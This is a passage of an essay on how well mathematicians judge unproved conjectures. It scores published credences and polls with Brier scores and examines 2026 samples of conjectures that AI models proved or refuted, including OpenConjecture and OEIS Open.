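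The base-rate reporter also loses money to bettors. A bettor who can do the quick check buys tickets at 0.60 in the first group and sells them at 0.60 in the second, gaining an average of 0.30 per ticket in both. So the objection applies to calibration over the whole collection, but not to calibration on every class that a fast program can recognise. Barak's other conditions also rule out the simplest version of the trick, since they require a credence of 0 for any point with too few connections to be in the clique.

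### Single statements and short lists

A credence of 0.9 in Goldbach's conjecture is harder to judge in this way. Kosoy and Appel prove that some problems have no optimal estimator without advice, and their main example amounts to having one question per size. An estimator that is optimal without advice must still match rival programs that have a fixed amount of it, and with one question per size, a single bit of advice could be the answer. Credences are therefore optimal only if they approach the correct value, 0 or 1, and for hard enough problems no fast program can produce such credences. Kosoy and Appel also doubt that a statement like "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability at all, because nobody knows how long it would take to settle a bet on it.

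A logical inductor assigns a credence to every statement, but the logical induction criterion constrains those credences only in the long run. An optimal estimator is judged on its performance across distributions of questions.

The choice of distribution matters less than in MacFie's theory. With enough advice, an optimal estimator stays optimal when a fast program reweights the questions, but the allowed error grows as the weight concentrates on rarer questions. Suppose ε is 0.0001, and one question in a hundred receives a credence between 0.7 and 0.8. Then the frequency of truths among these questions is guaranteed only to lie within √(0.0001/0.01) = 0.1 of that range. For a single question among billions, the allowed error is greater than 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

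Like the logical induction criterion, the Benford test and the definition of an optimal estimator are unaffected by any finite number of cases. The Brier score doesn't have this limitation, since anyone can compute it for a list of statements that mathematicians have already settled. But short lists provide little evidence about calibration. If a perfectly calibrated person gives credence 0.9 to 20 unrelated statements, there is about a 96% chance that the share that are true will be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Mathematical statements are often related, and then even a long list can provide little evidence, as when a billion statements all depend on one digit of π.

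## How well mathematicians' judgements have held up

Demski and Garrabrant's argument depends on mathematicians being good judges of unproved statements. The natural check is to collect the credences they stated while a question was open and score them once someone settles it, but mathematicians rarely state any. *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019), a post on computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, remarks that apart from P versus NP there is hardly any data on the odds researchers give to open problems.

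### Odds on open problems in complexity theory

One exception is Ryan Williams's 2018 paper *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*. He gave an 80% chance that P ≠ NP and a 50% chance that two classes of shallow circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, can solve the same problems. He also gave an 80% chance that NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, equals coNEXP, the class obtained by swapping the yes and no answers of NEXP problems. He warned that the numbers were not rigorous and that their order mattered more.

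These odds pass at least one test of coherence. If P = NP, then NEXP = coNEXP, so anyone who sees this should be at least as confident of the second equality as of the first. Williams gave the first a probability of 0.20 and the second 0.80.

Fortnow (2018), in *NP is Hard*, disagreed with him on both. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, thought that 20% for P = NP was nearly 20 percentage points too high. He also found NEXP = coNEXP hard to fathom, because it would give every easily describable tautology a short proof. Fortnow gave no exact figures, but suppose he had credence 0.99 in P ≠ NP and 0.10 in NEXP = coNEXP. Their Brier scores would then be:

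| Outcome | Williams | Fortnow |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| P = NP | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| NEXP = coNEXP | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| NEXP ≠ coNEXP | 0.64 | 0.01 |

A proof of P ≠ NP would tell us little about which of them judges better, but an answer to the less famous question would tell us more, whatever that answer was.

Theorists have also voted on P versus NP. In 2002, Gasarch reported in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 36* that 61 of 100 respondents expected P ≠ NP. The share rose to 83% in a second poll in 2012 and to 88% in a third, published in 2019 in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*. These percentages are shares of respondents, so they can't be scored as credences. If every respondent had credence 0.6 in P ≠ NP, all of them would vote for it, and the poll would show 100%.

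In the introduction to the second poll, in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74*, the editor recalls hearing John Hopcroft advise that someone who spends the week trying to prove P ≠ NP should set aside Friday afternoon for trying to prove P = NP. Friday afternoon is a tenth of the working week, but that doesn't imply a credence of 0.1 in P = NP, because how people divide their time also depends on what each result would be worth and how hard it would be to reach.

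### Five conjectures settled in 2026

P versus NP is still open, so nobody can score these judgements yet. But several other famous questions were settled in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Gowers had put at 90% or more. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November, so his Brier score is at most 0.01. Someone as agnostic as Odlyzko, at say 0.5, would have scored 0.25. This is one success for the confident side, and we can't tell from it whether 0.9 was a better estimate than 0.99 or merely a more cautious one.

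The other four conjectures turned out to be false. The first, Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives many such pairs, and the conjecture was that no arrangement gives substantially more. In May an OpenAI model found a new family of arrangements that does. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) quotes the company's statement that for nearly 80 years mathematicians had believed the best solutions looked roughly like square grids. The statement is good evidence that this expectation was common, but weak evidence of how firmly anyone held it, because the company had just refuted the conjecture and a refutation is more impressive if everybody was sure.

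The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). A determinant calculated from the map's derivatives measures how much the map scales area or volume near each point. For this map the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is a constant other than 0, some polynomial map undoes the original. According to Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions in July and stated that he had found it using Claude Fable 5. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension, but the two-dimensional case remains unsettled. So to score someone's earlier credence in "the Jacobian conjecture", we would need to know which dimensions they had in mind.

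The last two are assumptions about computing time. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the standard method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem, or APSP, asks for the shortest route between every two points of a network with n points, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses were that no algorithm could lower these exponents. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

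In a 2022 paper, Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu called it a "very believable hypothesis" that at least one of three assumptions holds: the 3SUM hypothesis for whole numbers, the APSP hypothesis for whole numbers, and the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). Roughly, SETH states that for satisfiability problems in general, no algorithm does substantially better than trying all 2^n combinations of values for n variables. The wording is careful, because believing that at least one assumption holds takes much less confidence than believing any particular one. Someone with independent credences of 0.7 in each would have credence 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 that at least one holds. Now that the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses have been refuted, the claim depends on SETH alone, and this person's credence drops to 0.7, or lower if the refutations also made them doubt SETH.

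Ryan Williams had already said in a talk, *On the Strong Exponential*, that he believed SETH was false and that this was the minority opinion. There had been hints about 3SUM as well. In an interview with Peterman, Williams described the linear decision tree, an unusual model of computation in which 3SUM can be solved with an exponent of 1.5. That didn't give an ordinary algorithm with a lower exponent, but it did show that the n² barrier depended on how one counts the work.

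The hypothesis also fails by a very small margin. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, if nothing else changes. Anyone who believed 3SUM takes roughly n² steps was nearly right, and a specialist who used the hypothesis as a rule of thumb was misled only slightly. A Brier score doesn't reflect this, because the hypothesis as stated is false.

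Suppose a mathematician had credence 0.9 in all five conjectures. The average Brier score would be

(0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 5 = 0.65,

far worse than the 0.25 for saying 0.5 every time. If the credences were calibrated and the conjectures unrelated, the chance of at most one being true would be about 1 in 2,200.

These five cases don't show that mathematicians are badly overconfident, because they aren't a random sample. They are on the list because they made news, and refuting a widely held belief makes more news than proving a minor one. The 3SUM and APSP results also came from a single paper, so they are not independent.

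Fortnow had made the same objection to people who cite past surprises in complexity theory as a reason to doubt that P ≠ NP. He wrote that they cherry-pick and ignore the vast majority of theorems that went the way everybody expected, as if past lottery winners made one's own ticket a good bet. He added that the field had seen no surprise on that scale since the early 1990s. Some proofs since then had been surprising, such as the proof that primality can be tested in polynomial time, but the theorems themselves were expected. The refutations of 2026 arguably end that quiet period. His point about cherry-picking still holds, and it applies equally to anyone who cites the Riemann hypothesis to show that mathematicians have good judgement.

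### Two hundred conjectures drawn at random

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, avoid cherry-picking by sampling. Their dataset, OpenConjecture, collects conjectures from mathematics papers posted since February 2026. Language models labelled 1,924 of these as still open. Jenne and colleagues drew 200 papers at random and then one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate the sample.

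Three OpenAI models then tried in turn to prove or refute the conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol went first, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried the ones still unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that remained after that. The later models could read the earlier attempts.

| Pass | Counterexamples | Proofs | Share of counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49 | 33 | 60% |
| Second | 15 | 11 | 58% |
| Third | 6 | 11 | 35% |
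| *Total* | 70 | 55 | 56% |

A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each answer and accepted 84%. No expert checked the answers, and Jenne and colleagues warn against treating the totals as rates of newly solved problems.

Taken at face value, the totals imply that at least 70 of the 200 conjectures (35%) are false, and as many as 145 if all the unresolved ones are false too. An author with credence 0.9 in each of their conjectures would expect about 10% to be false. But publishing a conjecture doesn't show how confident its author is. Some authors publish one only when they are nearly certain, and others to invite someone to refute it. Jenne and colleagues note that the open conjectures in papers include problems that nobody has seriously attempted.

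Many of the refuted statements also weren't quite what their authors meant. One model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has only one element. Another gave a network with one point, which it labelled a "literal counterexample". The reviewing model judged that in a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two passes, the authors had plausibly meant to exclude the case used. One such counterexample exploited a missing hypothesis in a conjecture in geometry. The author was confident in the intended statement, which may well be true. The author would lose a bet settled by the exact wording, but only because of a drafting error, so this is another way in which losing a bet can fail to reveal bad judgement.

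Even when conjectures say exactly what their authors meant, false ones can be overrepresented among those that get settled, because a single example can refute a general statement but a proof has to cover every case. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 conjectures are true, and that a model can prove 10% of the true ones and refute 60% of the false ones. It will produce 90 proofs and 60 refutations, so 40% of the conjectures it settles are false, compared with 10% of the whole collection.

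Something like this seems to have happened in the sample. The model reviewing the counterexamples from the first two passes classed about 60% of them as "off-the-shelf", meaning they were among the first things a specialist would try. The rest were standard constructions. In the third pass, counterexamples became rarer than proofs, and five of the six needed a less obvious idea. The change in the ratio isn't strong evidence by itself, because that pass had only 17 answers and a stronger model produced them.

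The proofs were not a fair sample of true conjectures either. Nine were proofs of conjectures that a later paper had already settled, and others followed quickly from known results. The closest thing to a forecast in the dataset is a language model's score for how likely each conjecture was to be solved soon, which is different from how likely it was to be true. The scores averaged 0.34 for the conjectures that the models went on to prove and 0.26 for those left unresolved, and the two groups' scores overlapped a lot.

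### Conjectures about integer sequences

A second sample has far more reliable answers. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) records many conjectures by its contributors. A Google DeepMind team translated 492 of them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave these to language models, which could submit a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them, or 30%, with a budget of at most $50 per conjecture.

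To select this set, the DeepMind team started with 2,649 conjectures and, instead of sampling at random, had a language model choose ones that were interesting but not famous, and suitable for automated proof. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the set. For almost half of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, so probably few people had worked on them.

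Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 settled 153 conjectures, and Adamczewski lists the 100 that cost the most to settle. Of these, 76 were proved and 24 disproved. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, where each attempt had a budget of $200, proofs and disproofs were about equally common. The difference suggests that most of the cheaper answers missing from the list are disproofs.

Cheap disproofs deserve suspicion, because the conjecture may have been mistranslated into Lean. In the discussion *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026), a contributor to the encyclopedia pointed out a disproof that used n = 0, although the original conjecture was only about positive numbers. Adamczewski recommended scepticism about any conjecture settled for less than $5. Of those listed at $5 or more, 63 were proved and 22 disproved, so about three in four were true.

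Even these include some mistakes. Antti Karttunen, who had proposed one of the supposedly false conjectures, found that two sequences had been mixed up in its translation. One of the "proofs" concerns the greatest number of regions that overlapping pentagrams can form, but the Lean version stated the problem using a definition that already contained the answer.

The proposers' records differ greatly. The models proved 16 of the 17 conjectures by Peter Bala on the list. Most of these state that certain differences between terms of a sequence are always divisible by a high power of a prime p, often p³ or more. A random number is divisible by 5³ with probability 1/125 and by 7³ with probability 1/343, so almost any claim of this sort that one made up would fail at once. Bala can evidently pick out the rare true ones. In his one conjecture that failed, a difference that should have been divisible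 by 7²⁵ was divisible only by 7²⁴.

Sun proposed seven of the 24 conjectures that the models disproved. One was that every whole number above 1 is a sum of two squares and two binomial coefficients of a certain type, which fails at 800,322,180. These refutations don't show that Sun has worse judgement than Bala. Like Goldbach, Sun often conjectures that every number has a representation of some kind, perhaps with a short list of exceptions. A finite calculation can refute such a conjecture if it is false, but there may be no known method that could prove it if it is true. His mistakes therefore tend to be found, while his correct conjectures tend to stay open.

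Some of the false conjectures show what a better judge could have noticed. In 2019 Amiram Eldar and Thomas Ordowski conjectured that, for n above 2, n is prime exactly when it divides the numerator of H(n − 2) minus its denominator, where H(n) is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n in lowest terms. This works for 5, since H(3) = 11/6 and 11 − 6 = 5, and for 7, since H(5) = 137/60 and 137 − 60 = 77. It fails at 283,686,649, the square of the prime 16,843.

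For every prime p from 5 onwards, the numerator of H(p − 1) is divisible by p². When p is 16,843, it is also divisible by p³, and the disproof shows that the square of any such prime is a counterexample to the conjecture. If the extra factor of p appears by chance, its probability is about 1/p. The sum of 1/p over the primes from 5 to 16,843 is about 1.7, and over all primes it is infinite. Heuristically, we should therefore expect infinitely many counterexamples, including one or two from primes up to 16,843. Anyone who saw this connection should have thought the conjecture almost certainly false, however many small cases they had checked. A related conjecture by the same two people fails at the same number, so two of the 24 disproofs come from the same oversight.

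Felix Fröhlich's conjecture that 2 × 100,943 × 3^m − 1 is never prime for m of 1 or more has a similar weakness. The chance that a number of this size is prime shrinks only about as fast as 1/m, so the sum of those chances over all m is infinite. Unless some pattern of divisors rules out every m, a prime should eventually turn up. One does at m = 39,101, and it has 18,662 digits. In both examples a rough calculation would have been a better guide than the run of cases in which the conjecture held.

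### Conviction from authority and examples

Mathematicians don't always make such calculations for themselves. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos showed arguments to students and research mathematicians, naming the expert who wrote them to only some readers. In some cases, both students and mathematicians found the argument more persuasive with the expert's name attached. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos concluded that authority matters only when readers are already unsure of an argument's status, as is the case with unproved conjectures.

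*How Mathematicians Obtain Conviction* (2014), co-written by Keith Weber, argues that mathematicians also become convinced by examples and by trust in other people's work, and that reading a proof doesn't always make them certain. These habits aren't necessarily faults. A number theorist who adopts a specialist's level of confidence in a conjecture about circuits will probably do better than one who works it out alone, provided the specialist has a good record.

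Agreement among mathematicians is weaker evidence when they didn't reach their views independently. If 100 respondents in a poll had each studied P versus NP on their own, 88 votes on one side would be impressive. If most of them took their view from the same few experts, the poll mainly measures what those experts think. The long-standing belief about square grids raises the same problem. Over eighty years of agreement, many people may have tried to improve on the grid and failed, which would be real evidence, or they may have repeated what Erdős had conjectured.

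### What a fair test would need

The evidence supports a modest version of Demski and Garrabrant's remark that mathematicians do not seem to struggle. Bala's congruences show that people can pick out true statements far more reliably than chance, at least where they can calculate examples, and the confident side was right about the Riemann hypothesis. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that mathematics is no harder to judge than empirical questions. Weather forecasters state a probability of rain every day and learn the outcome the next, whereas mathematicians have stated very few probabilities and have often waited decades for an answer, so they might be as well calibrated as forecasters or much worse.

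Even when mathematicians state credences, their calibration is hard to judge while some of the conjectures remain open. Suppose they give credence 0.9 to each of 100 conjectures, and after five years 63 are proved, 7 are refuted and 30 are still open. Of the 70 settled conjectures, 90% are true, which matches the stated credence exactly. But the share of all 100 that are true could be anywhere from 63% to 93%, depending on the 30 open ones.

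A better method would be to ask for the probabilities that, at a set deadline, a conjecture will have been proved, will have been refuted, or will still be open. Someone might answer 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65. If they gave the same answers for many conjectures, they would expect 0.25/0.35, or about 71%, of those settled by the deadline to be true. Beforehand, they could still have a credence of 0.85 that any one of the conjectures is true, because they expect most of the false ones to be refuted by the deadline. All three probabilities can be scored at the deadline, even if the conjecture is still open.

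The forecasts would test two skills, judging what is true and judging what people or machines can settle. The second has become harder. In August 2026 Anthropic published a result by Claude about the zeta function and said it did not expect the techniques used to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof came in November. This doesn't show that the remark was wrong, since it was only about those techniques, but few readers would have taken it as a sign that a proof was three months away.

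Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that, that same August, the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, picked out 68 unsolved ones that he considered both significant and difficult. Epoch AI (2026) reports that 17 have since been solved. Bloom hadn't predicted that the problems would stay open, so this isn't a failure of calibration, but a quarter of them were solved in a short time even though he had chosen them for their difficulty.

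The same speed makes a proper test practical for the first time. Adamczewski counted 160 of the 492 OEIS conjectures as settled across all his experiments, which leaves 332 that are stated exactly and whose answers can be checked automatically. Number theorists could give their three probabilities for each of these now, after confirming that the Lean version matches what the proposer meant. About 100 unrelated conjectures would be enough to distinguish a group that is right 90% of the time when it says 0.9 from one that is right only 80% of the time. Related conjectures, like Eldar and Ordowski's pair, would have to count as one.

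Comparing mathematics with empirical matters would require the same people to also forecast empirical questions with the same deadline, such as the results of planned experiments. A fairer measure than raw scores is how much each person improves on always reporting the base rate for each set of questions, because one set might be easier than the other. If mathematicians improved on the base rate about as much for conjectures as for experiments, that would be quantitative evidence for Demski and Garrabrant's remark.
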